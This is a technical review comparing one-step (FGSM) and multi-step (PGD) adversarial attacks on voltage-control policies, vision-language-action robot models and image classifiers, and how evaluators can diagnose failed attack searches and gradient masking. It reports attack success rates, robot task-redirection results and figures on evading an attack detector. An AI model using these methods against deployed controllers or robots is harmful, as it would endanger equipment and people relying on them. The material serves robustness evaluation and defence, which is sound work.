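Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, found that which attack did more damage depended on how they measured it. Their policy controls devices such as inverters, capacitors and batteries on a simulated electricity network with 123 buses (connection points). It makes one decision per hour for 24 hours, and it should keep the voltage at each bus within 5% of the nominal value. They trained it with a double deep Q-network, which overestimates Q-values less than a standard deep Q-network does.

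The attacker could change only the voltage readings, each by at most 0.1. If the policy reads voltages as fractions of the nominal value, this is twice the deviation that the power network allows, so the attacker could make a healthy bus look dangerous or hide a real fault. PGD took 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random start, so its steps total 0.25, or 2.5 times the limit. Both attacks used a loss based on the action with the lowest Q-value. The results cover 50 episodes and include no measure of spread.

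| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per episode | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average fall in Q-value per attack | none | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Share of readings moved by the full 0.1 | none | 92.1% | 43.9% |

FGSM lowered the reward more, but PGD caused 81% more violations and lowered the Q-value twice as much. PGD's search evidently relied on the network's own Q-value estimates and found perturbations that led the policy to actions with lower estimates, but the true reward did not follow those estimates.

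The reward subtracts penalties for voltage deviations, device operation and power lost in the network. An attack can therefore lower it by making the policy switch equipment too often, even if the voltages stay within limits. FGSM may have caused more of this switching, or it may have caused fewer but larger voltage deviations, but Chung and Zhang do not break the reward down into its parts. For an operator worried about damaged equipment, voltage violations probably matter more than the reward, and PGD clearly did more damage by that measure.

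Chung and Zhang attribute the difference partly to PGD's perturbation having less than half the magnitude of FGSM's. The 43.9% figure doesn't support this, because it is only the share of readings that PGD moved by the full amount, and the others could have moved by nearly as much. The 7.9% of readings that FGSM did not move by the full amount presumably had a gradient of zero.

The mismatch between a surrogate and the final outcome also appears on robots. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, tried to make a robot perform a task chosen by the attacker. On recorded images from one scene, three perturbations produced actions closer to the desired ones than a fourth did. But when the robot ran, only the fourth succeeded. An early change in action had taken the robot to places that the recordings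 did not cover.

### Robots that act on camera images

PGD has its largest advantage against vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly from demonstrations, not from a reward. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) attacked two such models with both methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. OpenVLA-OFT outputs movements directly, while DeepThinkVLA first writes out a plan in words.

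The budget ε was an L-infinity limit on the change to the image, and PGD took ten steps of ε/4, for a total reach of 2.5 times the budget. Each success rate covers 600 episodes, with five attempts at each of 40 tasks for each of three random seeds. The figure after each ± is half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

| Attack and budget | OpenVLA-OFT success | DeepThinkVLA success |
|---|---|---|
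| None | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 83.8 ± 12.4% | 75.0 ± 8.3% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 35.2 ± 12.0% | 75.5 ± 9.3% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5 ± 13.2% | 55.8 ± 12.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 18.2 ± 9.1% | 49.8 ± 11.2% |

PGD does far more damage than FGSM to OpenVLA-OFT. Under FGSM, the model still completes five out of six tasks, and raising the budget to 32/255 only lowers its success rate to 78.8%. PGD lowers it to 35.2% with a budget of just 4/255, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the model seem robust.

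PGD did more damage than FGSM on all four groups of tasks. At 8/255, PGD cut success to 40% on one group and to about 10% on the other three, while FGSM left it between 87% and 99% on three groups. On the group with the longest tasks, success averaged 57% under FGSM, but the result varied greatly between seeds.

FGSM and PGD have almost the same effect on DeepThinkVLA. At 4/255 the two success rates are practically equal, and at 8/255 PGD is ahead by six points, well within the uncertainty. OpenVLA-OFT looks more robust than DeepThinkVLA under FGSM, but much less robust under PGD.

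Trinh and colleagues also attacked a third model, RD-VLA, which refines its internal representation repeatedly before acting. PGD reduced its success rate to zero at both budgets. They did not run FGSM directly on RD-VLA because, they argued, PGD "strictly dominates" FGSM on the same model. Their DeepThinkVLA result at 4/255 does not support this claim, and neither do the reversals on navigation tasks and A2C policies. The FGSM figures they list for RD-VLA, 87.7% and 65.2%, come from perturbations computed on DeepThinkVLA, so comparing them with the PGD results would mix the effect of extra steps with the effect of access to the target model.

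A smaller test used OpenVLA-7B, a related model without extra training on the test tasks, with 60 episodes per task and a budget of 8/255. FGSM reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points at closing a drawer and 35 at opening one, but raised it by 6.7 at moving one object near another. PGD reduced the success rate on these tasks by 20, 45 and 20 points, respectively. The unattacked model succeeded only 10% of the time on a fourth task, picking up a drinks can, and the attacks raised this by 28 and 33 points. An attack can hardly worsen a policy that already fails, as with the PPO lander. Trinh and colleagues left the fourth task out of the comparison.

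Two other papers on image-driven robots varied the number of PGD steps but included no standard FGSM attack. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used steps of 1/255 with a budget of 4/255. More steps caused more failures, though fewer than six were enough for the attack to work well. At this step size, a single step would be FGSM with a quarter of the budget, and a pixel needs four steps to use all of it, so the early gains may come simply from larger changes to the pixels.

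*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tested longer runs, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of one sixteenth of that. The attacker perturbed only some of the images that the policy received. On one task, the robot's success rate was 78% with 50 steps, 56% with 200 and 64% with 500. The last rise may be chance, but the extra 300 steps didn't help the attacker. Even the shortest run had a reach of 3.1 times the budget, enough to cross the box, so the attack's improvement between 50 and 200 steps must have come from a better search and not just from greater distance.

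### The comparisons side by side

The last table puts the main results together. For Qbert it uses the deceptive-policy loss, and for navigation the loss based on sampled actions.

| Policy and measure | Norm | PGD steps (reach) | No attack | FGSM | PGD | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiaoben and colleagues, Qbert DQN, score | L2 | 10 (not given) | 9,402 | 193.8 | 13.8 | PGD |
| Qiaoben and colleagues, Qbert A2C, score | L2 | 10 (not given) | 13,564 | 47 | 301 | FGSM |
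| Duan and colleagues, Goal, reward | L∞ | 50 (3.9) | 26.04 | 23.06 | 24.64 | FGSM |
| Duan and colleagues, Goal, reward | L∞ | 100 (7.8) | 26.04 | 23.06 | 22.96 | About equal |
| Mohan and colleagues, lander DQN, relative area | L∞ | 10 (1) | 1 | 0.793 | 0.848 | FGSM, perhaps by chance |
| Mohan and colleagues, lander SAC, relative area | L2, as stated | 10 (1) | 1 | 0.967 | 0.590 | PGD |
| Chung and Zhang, voltage control, reward | L∞ | 20 (2.5) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | FGSM |
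| Chung and Zhang, voltage control, violations | L∞ | 20 (2.5) | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 | PGD |
| Trinh and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT at 8/255, success | L∞ | 10 (2.5) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 18.2% | PGD |
| Trinh and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA at 8/255, success | L∞ | 10 (2.5) | 93.0% | 55.8% | 49.8% | PGD, within the uncertainty |

Neither attack does more damage in every experiment, and PGD's number of steps and reach do not predict which one will. Each attack does more damage in some experiments at a reach of 1 and in some at 2.5. On the return and success measures, excluding the voltage policy's negative rewards, FGSM's lead in this table is at most about 6% of the unattacked result, while PGD's lead is 38% on the SAC lander and 68% on OpenVLA-OFT. FGSM has some larger leads outside the table, such as 18% on Space Invaders against DQN with the cross-entropy loss, but none is close to PGD's largest.

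An evaluator who skips PGD risks missing most of a policy's weakness, usually much more than they would miss by skipping FGSM. But FGSM adds so little computation that there is no good reason to skip it. The lower of the returns measured under the two attacks is the better estimate of the worst case.

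## Why can more steps do less damage, and how can the cause be found?

When FGSM and PGD have the same budget and norm, FGSM's perturbation $\delta_F$ is one of the points that PGD may choose. The highest loss in the box therefore can't be lower than FGSM's:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(s+\delta)\ \ge\ L(s+\delta_F).$$

If PGD ends with a lower surrogate loss than FGSM, its search has failed, because it missed a better point that FGSM found with a single gradient. If PGD ends with a higher loss but reduces the policy's return by less, either the surrogate loss predicts the effect on return poorly or the difference is due to chance.

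An evaluator can tell a failed search from a poor surrogate by comparing the two attacks' losses on the same observations. Averages over attacked episodes are misleading, because the two attacks lead to different states once either has changed an action. The evaluator can instead record perhaps 1,000 observations, run both attacks on each, and count how often PGD ends with the lower loss. Some observations should come from attacked episodes, since a policy may be easier or harder to attack once it is off course.

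As another test, the evaluator can include FGSM's perturbation among those PGD has visited and have PGD return the one with the highest loss. If the loss is deterministic, PGD's surrogate loss can then never be lower than FGSM's. If FGSM still lowers the return more, the reason can't be that PGD reached a lower loss.

### Are the attacks comparable, and is the difference real?

Even a perfect PGD search is guaranteed to do at least as much damage as FGSM only if FGSM's point lies inside PGD's search region. On the lander, FGSM's point is an L2 distance of 2.83ε from the clean observation, so PGD limited to an L2 ball of radius ε cannot reach it and could do less damage. The simplest check is to measure both perturbations in the L2 and L∞ norms just before they reach the policy, after all clipping and normalisation.

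FGSM and PGD should also be compared using the same loss. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes two one-step attacks on the same policy for a simulated running robot. One pulls the policy's output towards a target action, and the other lowers the critic's estimate of the action's value. Using one loss for FGSM and the other for PGD would mix the effect of the loss with the effect of extra steps.

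The choice of loss can greatly change how much damage an attack does. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked a four-legged robot's policy that averaged 5,861 points without an attack. At the same L-infinity budget of 0.15, its score fell to 5,071 under an attack based on the critic, 1,648 under one based on KL divergence, and −841 under one based on their deceptive policy.

A small difference in return may also be due to chance. The DQN lander that Mohan and colleagues attacked averaged 273 points in its best stretch of training, so FGSM's lead over PGD is about 15 points per episode, averaged over the range of budgets. When they rounded the readings to 16 levels as a defence, the order reversed, and PGD did more damage (a score of 0.429) than FGSM (0.547).

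Pairing the episodes makes chance easier to rule out. Mohan and colleagues' software computes each episode's random seed from the experiment's seed and the episode number, so both attacks can face the same starting conditions. The evaluator can then subtract one return from the other, episode by episode. If both returns have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

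$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With σ = 100 and ρ = 0.8 (invented figures), a difference of 15 points exceeds twice its standard error after about 71 pairs of episodes. Without pairing, the same precision takes about 356 episodes per attack. Pairing helps less if the attacks soon send the craft along very different paths, because that lowers the correlation.

### Steps that fall short or cancel out

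PGD can end with a lower loss than FGSM because its steps don't carry it far enough. This may have happened when Mohan and colleagues attacked the DQN lander, because their PGD had a reach of exactly 1. They say FGSM does better because one gradient step is enough to push the observation into a region where the policy acts differently, which may explain why FGSM works but doesn't explain why PGD does worse.

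To find the cause, one can repeat PGD with several values of α/ε and record the loss, the return and the share of readings at the edge of the budget. If longer steps raise both the loss and the share, the original steps were too short. A low share alone is weak evidence of short steps. In the voltage-control experiment, PGD moved fewer than half the readings by the full amount despite a reach of 2.5, which can also happen when gradients change sign or the loss peaks inside the box.

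Short steps may also explain a result in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (ul Abdeen and Jin, 2025). In attacks on PPO policies for three simulated robots, at budgets up to 2.0, FGSM did more damage than either PGD or the basic iterative method. Ul Abdeen and Jin say that the iterative attacks moved the observation less, partly because of "re-sampling and repeated clipping". Clipping to the box can't be the reason, because a clipped reading is still changed by the full budget. The steps must have been too few or too short, or they must have cancelled out.

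Their description of the attacks gives neither the step size nor the number of steps. If they drew a new action at every step, the sign of each step may have been close to a coin flip. Ten steps of ε/10 with random signs move a reading only about 0.25ε from its clean value on average, while FGSM moves it by the full ε.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer a more general test of whether an attack has stopped too early. They track the best loss found so far and measure how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If it was 1% or more, the attack needs more steps or a different step size. A ten-step attack always fails this test if it makes any progress, because the last ten steps are the whole attack. The evaluator would have to run more steps, perhaps 50, to see when the loss levels off.

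An attack can also find a good point and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Comparing the last loss with the highest loss along the path reveals this error, and returning the best point fixes it.

If PGD is cycling, more steps won't help. Doldo and colleagues look for repeated perturbations, and point out that a cycle also makes the cosine between the signs of successive gradients settle at a constant value. If no gradient entry is zero, this cosine is 1 minus twice the share of coordinates whose signs differ. In one run on an image classifier, it settled near 0.7, so about 15% of the signs were flipping at every step. The cosine between gradients two steps apart rose to 1, which showed that PGD was alternating between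 two points. A random restart or a different step size may break such a cycle.

### Losses that change from one calculation to the next

When the loss depends on sampled actions, later PGD steps can undo earlier ones. This may be why 50-step PGD did less damage than FGSM in Duan and colleagues' navigation experiments.

To detect the problem, the evaluator can compute the loss and gradient 100 times at the same observation, drawing new actions each time. If the gradient's signs change, the randomness comes from sampling. Pintor and colleagues' test instead compares the loss at an input with its values at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001. An average change of 10% or more indicates a problem. This test divides by the loss at the original input, and a divergence loss is zero at the clean observation, so the evaluator should run the test at a perturbed observation.

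One remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did to attack randomised image classifiers. The same method works for sampled actions, though using a divergence between whole action distributions avoids the sampling.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Athalye and colleagues are also the source of the rule that one-step attacks beating iterative ones is a sign of gradient masking. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe masking in three forms:

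- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the model rounds its inputs or because the computer's arithmetic loses precision.
- **Stochastic gradients** change with random choices that the model makes when it runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long chain of calculations.

Athalye and colleagues base the rule on the argument that an iterative attack is strictly stronger than a single-step one, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The iterative attack is stronger in terms of what it could find, but not for every choice of α and K. They ran their own attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge. A ten-step attack with a reach of 1 can do less damage than FGSM without any masking, so an evaluator should first rule out short steps as the cause.

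They list four other warning signs. The next table adapts all five to a policy, replacing any use of a classifier's errors with the surrogate loss.

| Warning sign in a classifier | Equivalent sign in a policy |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | FGSM reaches a higher loss than PGD at the same observation |
| An attack without access to gradients beats one with access | A transferred or gradient-free perturbation reaches a higher loss than PGD |
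| An attack with no limit on its size sometimes fails | With a huge budget, PGD can't change the preferred action, although the policy takes other actions elsewhere |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Random points in the box reach a higher loss than PGD |
| A larger budget doesn't help | The loss that PGD finds stops rising, or falls, as ε grows |

The last sign is ambiguous, because a loss may already have reached its highest possible value. A plateau in the *return* is even more ambiguous. In ul Abdeen and Jin's experiments, the running robot kept about 1,500 of its 2,500 points at ε = 2.0, which they interpret as possible resilience. It could equally mean that the attacks searched badly. FGSM always uses the full budget, but at such a large ε the slope at the clean observation may be a poor guide to the loss at the corner where FGSM lands.

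*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes yet another sign.

The 2022 paper, which tests image classifiers, treats a large gap between one-step and multi-step attacks as evidence of masking even when the multi-step attack is stronger, on the grounds that the first gradient was a poor guide. This criterion seems too strict. In the earlier two-coordinate example, every gradient was correct, and PGD reached three times FGSM's loss only because the slope changed smoothly across the box.

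Transferred attacks test for masking more directly. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how to build one for a DQN policy. The attacker records observations and the policy's Q-values, trains a second network to predict the Q-values from the observations, and computes perturbations on that copy. If these perturbations raise the original policy's loss more than direct PGD does within the same budget, direct PGD has missed a stronger attack. If they don't, that is only weak evidence against masking, because the copy may be a poor match.

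A gradient-free search needs no copy. SPSA, for example, estimates the slope from the loss at pairs of random nearby points. For the lander, trying all 256 corners of the box is simpler and more thorough. If the policy rounds its inputs, the attacker can also recover a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues run the network normally, but calculate the gradient as if rounding changed nothing.

Auto-PGD, with its adaptive step size, is another useful comparison, especially with a different loss. Croce and Hein designed one that doesn't depend on the scale of a classifier's scores. For a policy that chooses among at least three actions by their Q-values, it becomes

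$$L=-\frac{Q_{a^*}-\max_{a\ne a^*}Q_a}{Q_{(1)}-Q_{(3)}},$$

where $Q_{(1)}$ and $Q_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest Q-values at the perturbed observation. With Q-values of 120, 100 and 90, and the first action preferred, the loss is −20/30, or −0.67. Multiplying every Q-value by ten leaves the loss unchanged, while cross-entropy would lose its gradient to rounding. Across Croce and Hein's 43 image classifiers, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 48.5% with this loss and 54.0% with cross-entropy.

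### Image classifiers trained by policy gradient

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) shows how much a failed search can exaggerate robustness. Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely. The image was the observation, the chosen label was the action, and a correct label earned a reward of 1. The classifier picked a label at random half the time to explore.

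Each episode lasts a single step, so these classifiers' actions have no later consequences and the classifiers are not controllers. Zou and colleagues compared them with classifiers that used the same six-layer network but learned directly from the correct labels (supervised learning). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | Budget | Supervised | Policy gradient |
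|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, 250 steps | L2, 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 250 steps | L2, 2.0 | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | L∞, 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 7.0, norm not stated | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| PGD perturbations computed on the supervised classifier | L2, 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Policy-gradient training did not make the classifier far more robust, although it appeared to under PGD with a budget of 7.0. The transferred perturbations, which had the same norm and budget, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.3%, so direct PGD missed harmful perturbations for at least 47% of the images.

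The Auto-PGD result seems to confirm this, but Auto-PGD probably had a smaller budget than ordinary PGD. It left the supervised classifier with 15.4% accuracy, while ordinary PGD left it with 5.0%, and an attack as strong as Auto-PGD should not do worse with the same budget. An L-infinity limit of 7/255 would roughly fit the figures, though this is a guess. The fall from 55.8% to 16.7% may therefore reflect both a better search and a different search region.

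The L-infinity result gives firmer evidence, because one region lies inside the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each by at most 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74 .$$

The L2 attack, with a budget of 2.0, could therefore have used any perturbation in the small box. PGD in the small box reduced the policy-gradient classifier's accuracy to 15.8%, but PGD in the larger ball reduced it only to 69.1%. The L2 search must therefore have missed a successful perturbation on at least 53% of the images.

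To find out why PGD made so little progress, Zou and colleagues also computed the cosine between successive gradients during the attack, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and negative if a step partly reverses the one before. The cosine stayed near 0.8 for the supervised classifier but fell to about −0.2 for the policy-gradient one. The policy-gradient classifier's gradients were also shorter, with a length of about 0.1 against 0.6. Length alone can't explain why PGD moved so little, because each L2 step divides the gradient by its length and so moves the same distance.

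A rough calculation shows what the difference in direction means. Suppose that steps one apart have cosine $c$, steps two apart have cosine $c^2$, and so on. Without projection, $n$ steps of size α then carry the image a typical distance of

$$\alpha\sqrt{n\,\frac{1+c}{1-c}} .$$

Zou and colleagues used steps of 0.3, for a nominal reach of 10.7. Under this assumption, PGD would get to the edge of the ball in about 60 steps on the supervised classifier but would need about 820 on the policy-gradient one, where 250 steps would cover only 55% of the distance. A reach well above 2 therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack uses its full budget.

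Zou and colleagues attribute the unstable gradients to the randomness of policy-gradient training. Their experiment can't establish this, because they also trained the policy-gradient classifiers for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for only 100. The L2 attack may have failed on supervised classifiers too. ResNet-18, a deeper supervised network, kept 46.1% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, which is enough to change every pixel value by 32 brightness levels. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD could bring undefended classifiers close to zero accuracy, typically in three steps on an ImageNet classifier with a budget of only four levels.

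Many control policies also learn by policy gradient, so their gradients could be unstable in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that they are. An evaluator can check by recording the cosine similarity between successive gradients during an attack, then trying transferred perturbations and a second norm whose allowed region lies inside that of the first.

### Higher loss, less damage

The rule about one-step attacks is weaker when the evaluator measures damage by return. The attacker's loss and the final score both concern a single answer when the target is a classifier, but for a policy the loss measures a change in one action, while the return depends on which action replaces it and what happens afterwards. FGSM can therefore do more damage than PGD even if every gradient is accurate and PGD finds the highest possible loss.

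Suppose the lander is tilting, and the policy's preferred action, firing the left engine, would straighten it. FGSM lowers the probability of this action to 0.2 and makes firing the right engine most probable. PGD lowers it further, to 0.05, but makes doing nothing most probable. PGD reaches a higher cross-entropy loss, 3.0 against FGSM's 1.6, because the loss depends only on the probability of the preferred action. But FGSM does more damage, because firing the wrong engine tips the lander over faster than doing nothing.

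An attack's later consequences can matter even more. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a grid where one square is worth +1 and another −1, and the policy must move right at a particular crossing to reach either. An attack that always pushes the policy away from its preferred action prevents that move, so the policy never reaches the −1. A weaker attack might fail at the crossing but succeed a few squares later, sending the policy to the −1.

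Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that consider only the current time step "myopic". They proved that several common myopic attacks can miss the most damaging adversary even when they optimise their own objective perfectly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) showed the same limitation on simulated robots. A strong gradient attack made a robot stop moving, which still earned a small positive reward, while an adversary trained by reinforcement learning made it run backwards and collect a large negative reward.

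Evaluators should therefore report the surrogate loss as well as the return for each attack. If PGD reaches the higher loss but does less damage over enough paired episodes, changing α or K is unlikely to solve the problem. The attack needs a surrogate that accounts for later rewards.

The PA-AD attack of Sun and colleagues has two parts. One uses reinforcement learning to learn which change in the policy's action probabilities would do the most harm over the whole episode. The other searches for a perturbation that pushes the policy as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues proved that some adversary of this kind is optimal, provided that the second part pushes the policy as far as the budget allows. A better gradient search then helps the attacker reduce the return, because the search follows a direction learned for that purpose.

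## What does the gap between the two attacks reveal about a policy's loss landscape?

Once an evaluator has ruled out short steps, random losses and gradient masking, any gap between the surrogate losses that FGSM and PGD reach must come from the shape of the loss inside the box. A gap between the returns under the two attacks is much weaker evidence of that shape. PGD lowered the SAC lander's return far more than FGSM did, but not the DQN lander's, possibly because of what each lander did after its actions changed.

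### Three measures of shape

Let $g$ be the gradient at the clean observation, $\delta_F$ FGSM's perturbation and $\delta_P$ PGD's. Two ratios compare the gains in loss:

$$\text{linear fit}=\frac{L(s+\delta_F)-L(s)}{\epsilon\|g\|_1},\qquad \text{PGD advantage}=\frac{L(s+\delta_P)-L(s)}{L(s+\delta_F)-L(s)} .$$

The linear fit is FGSM's actual gain divided by the gain that the straight-line approximation predicts. A third measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine between $g$ and the gradient at a perturbed observation.

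The next table applies all three to the earlier loss $2\delta_1+\delta_2-10\,\delta_1\delta_2$. PGD takes seven steps of 2.5ε/7 from the clean observation.

| ε | Predicted gain | FGSM gain | PGD gain | Linear fit | PGD advantage | Alignment at FGSM's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 3 | −0.45 |
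| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.17 | 7 | −0.71 |

At ε = 0.2, PGD's gain equals the predicted gain of 0.6 only by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that the loss is linear. The prediction is for FGSM's corner, (0.2, 0.2), while PGD ends at (0.2, −0.2), where the same linear approximation predicts a gain of only 0.2. At ε = 0.25, PGD's gain no longer equals the predicted gain.

The loss function is the same in every row, so a PGD advantage of 1 or 7 describes the policy only together with a budget. The ratio is also unstable when FGSM's gain is small, and it is undefined here at ε = 0.3, where that gain is exactly zero. With many observations, dividing PGD's total gain by FGSM's total gain is therefore more reliable than averaging the ratios. With a divergence loss, the gradient at the clean observation is zero, so the linear fit and the alignment are undefined there.

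Other researchers measure the error of the straight-line approximation as a difference. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) takes the error at FGSM's point, while Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest error anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(s+\delta)-L(s)-g^\top\delta\big| .$$

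In the example with ε = 0.2, γ is 0.4. The predicted gain plus γ is 1.0, and no perturbation can change the loss by more than that. The loss falls by exactly 1.0 at the corner (−0.2, −0.2). For image classifiers at ε = 8/255, Qin and colleagues found values of γ from about 0.1 to about 10. They searched for the largest error with 50 gradient steps, so their values may be too low for the same reasons that PGD's loss may be.

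### A curved loss that neither attack notices

FGSM and PGD both start along the same gradient, so they can miss the same curvature. Take the loss $\delta_1+\delta_2+10(\delta_1-\delta_2)^2$ with ε = 0.2. The gradient is (1, 1) at the clean observation and wherever the two coordinates are equal. FGSM and PGD from the clean observation therefore both end at (0.2, 0.2) with a loss of 0.4, as the linear approximation predicts. All three measures equal 1, yet the loss at (0.2, −0.2) is 1.6.

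Gradients at random points reveal the curvature. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) computes gradient alignment at points drawn uniformly from the box. In this example the average alignment is 0.47, far from 1. A random start also helps PGD. With steps of ε/4, it reaches one of the two best corners from about 77% of starting points.

Averaging the alignment over random points can hide poor alignment at the corners, because most of the points lie well inside the box. For the loss in the table at ε = 0.2, the average alignment is 0.83, but the alignment at FGSM's corner is −0.45, meaning that the gradient there points in a broadly opposite direction, so it is worth computing both. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses a measure that needs no gradients, which checks whether the loss between two random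 points in the box lies on the straight line joining their losses.

### What each pattern supports

If FGSM and PGD gain equally and the linear fit is close to 1, the simplest explanation is that the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results for an image classifier give a rough idea of the values to expect. When its alignment was about 0.95, PGD's average loss was never more than 1.05 times FGSM's. When its alignment later fell to 0.05, the perturbations from the two attacks were nearly at right angles.

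If FGSM and PGD achieve equal gains but the linear fit is well away from 1, as in the first two rows of the table, this suggests that the loss is curved but its slopes keep their signs. Curvature alone does not give PGD a large advantage, because FGSM already picks the best corner of the box unless some slope changes sign inside it. If PGD's gain is smaller than FGSM's, PGD's search has failed, and the ratio reflects the search more than the landscape.

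Zou and colleagues describe their policy-gradient classifiers as having a flatter loss landscape with smaller gradients. But only changes in the gradients' direction, not their size, would hinder a sign step, and a flat loss can still have such changes.

Some of the curvature comes from the loss function rather than the network. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials of the action scores, minus the preferred action's score, so it is convex in the scores. Suppose a policy with two actions prefers one by 5 points, and FGSM's step linearly reduces this lead by 6 points. The increase in cross-entropy predicted from the gradient is 0.04, but the actual increase is 1.31, about 33 times as much.

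Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so if the scores are linear along FGSM's step, it rises at least as much as a straight line predicts. A linear fit below 1 therefore proves that the scores are nonlinear along the step, but the softmax alone can produce a fit above 1. With three or more actions, the softmax can also produce a PGD advantage, because the preferred action's main rival may change partway through the attack. To measure the network alone, an evaluator can apply the three measures to the difference between one fixed rival's score and the preferred action's score.

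### How ReLU networks produce both patterns

Most image-processing networks and many control policies use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so the borders between the network's linear regions lie where a unit's input crosses zero.

A loss function of one coordinate shows why such a switch can produce either pattern. Suppose the slope is 1 up to δ = 0.1, and ε = 0.12.

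- If the slope then drops to 0.5, FGSM gains 0.11, and PGD can't do better.
- If the slope then drops to −2, FGSM overshoots the peak and gains only 0.06, while PGD with short steps can get close to the maximum of 0.1.

When the budget is below 0.1, both losses are linear on the side where they rise, and FGSM is optimal for both. The answer depends on ε, because a larger box contains more switches, and on whether those switches reverse a slope or only change its steepness.

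Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced an extreme case to a single filter in a small image classifier with one layer of four filters. During training, this filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Most of its units were off on a clean image, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on and turned the gradient almost at right angles, with an alignment of 0.08. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment to 0.71.

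Policies also have linear regions. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted them for ReLU policies that control four simulated walking and swimming robots. They used PPO to train networks of 18 sizes, from 32 to 192 units, with five random seeds for each size. For a running robot, the number of region boundaries along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% during training. The number also rose gradually for a lunar lander.

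The density of regions depended mainly on the number of units and was slightly higher in deeper networks. Cohan and colleagues counted boundaries between successive states and didn't test any attacks, so their results don't show how many boundaries lie within a budget of 0.05. They also didn't measure how much the slope changes at each boundary, and a policy could cross many boundaries with hardly any change in slope.

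An evaluator can check directly for boundaries between the clean observation and FGSM's point with two forward passes, one at each point. All observations that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a convex region, so if the two points share a pattern, the scores are exactly linear between them. For the lander, 256 passes, one for each corner, are enough to check the whole box, because if all the corners share a pattern, so does every point inside. Policies with smooth units such as tanh have no such regions, so an evaluator has to rely on the three measures.

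### What experiments show about policies

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, came closest to measuring how well a linear approximation fits the loss of trained policies. For double-DQN policies on Atari games, they took one step along the gradient's sign and subtracted the cross-entropy predicted by the linear approximation from the actual cross-entropy. The difference was consistently negative on clean frames, so the loss rose less than predicted. If the action probabilities come from a softmax, the convexity argument implies that the network's scores were not linear over that step.

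However, their step does not have a fixed budget. They divide it by the gradient's length, so it is longer where the gradient is small, and some of the error may come from these long steps. The result also can't show whether PGD would have gained much more than FGSM.

The difference was clearly larger on attacked frames than on clean ones, so it can be used to detect attacks. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, the test caught at least 99.4% of FGSM frames in each of seven games, and 91% to 100% of frames from a multi-step attack with momentum. Attackers who designed their perturbations to evade the test cut the detection rate to between 38% and 85%. The local shape of the loss at a clean frame therefore does not reliably predict its shape at an attacked one.

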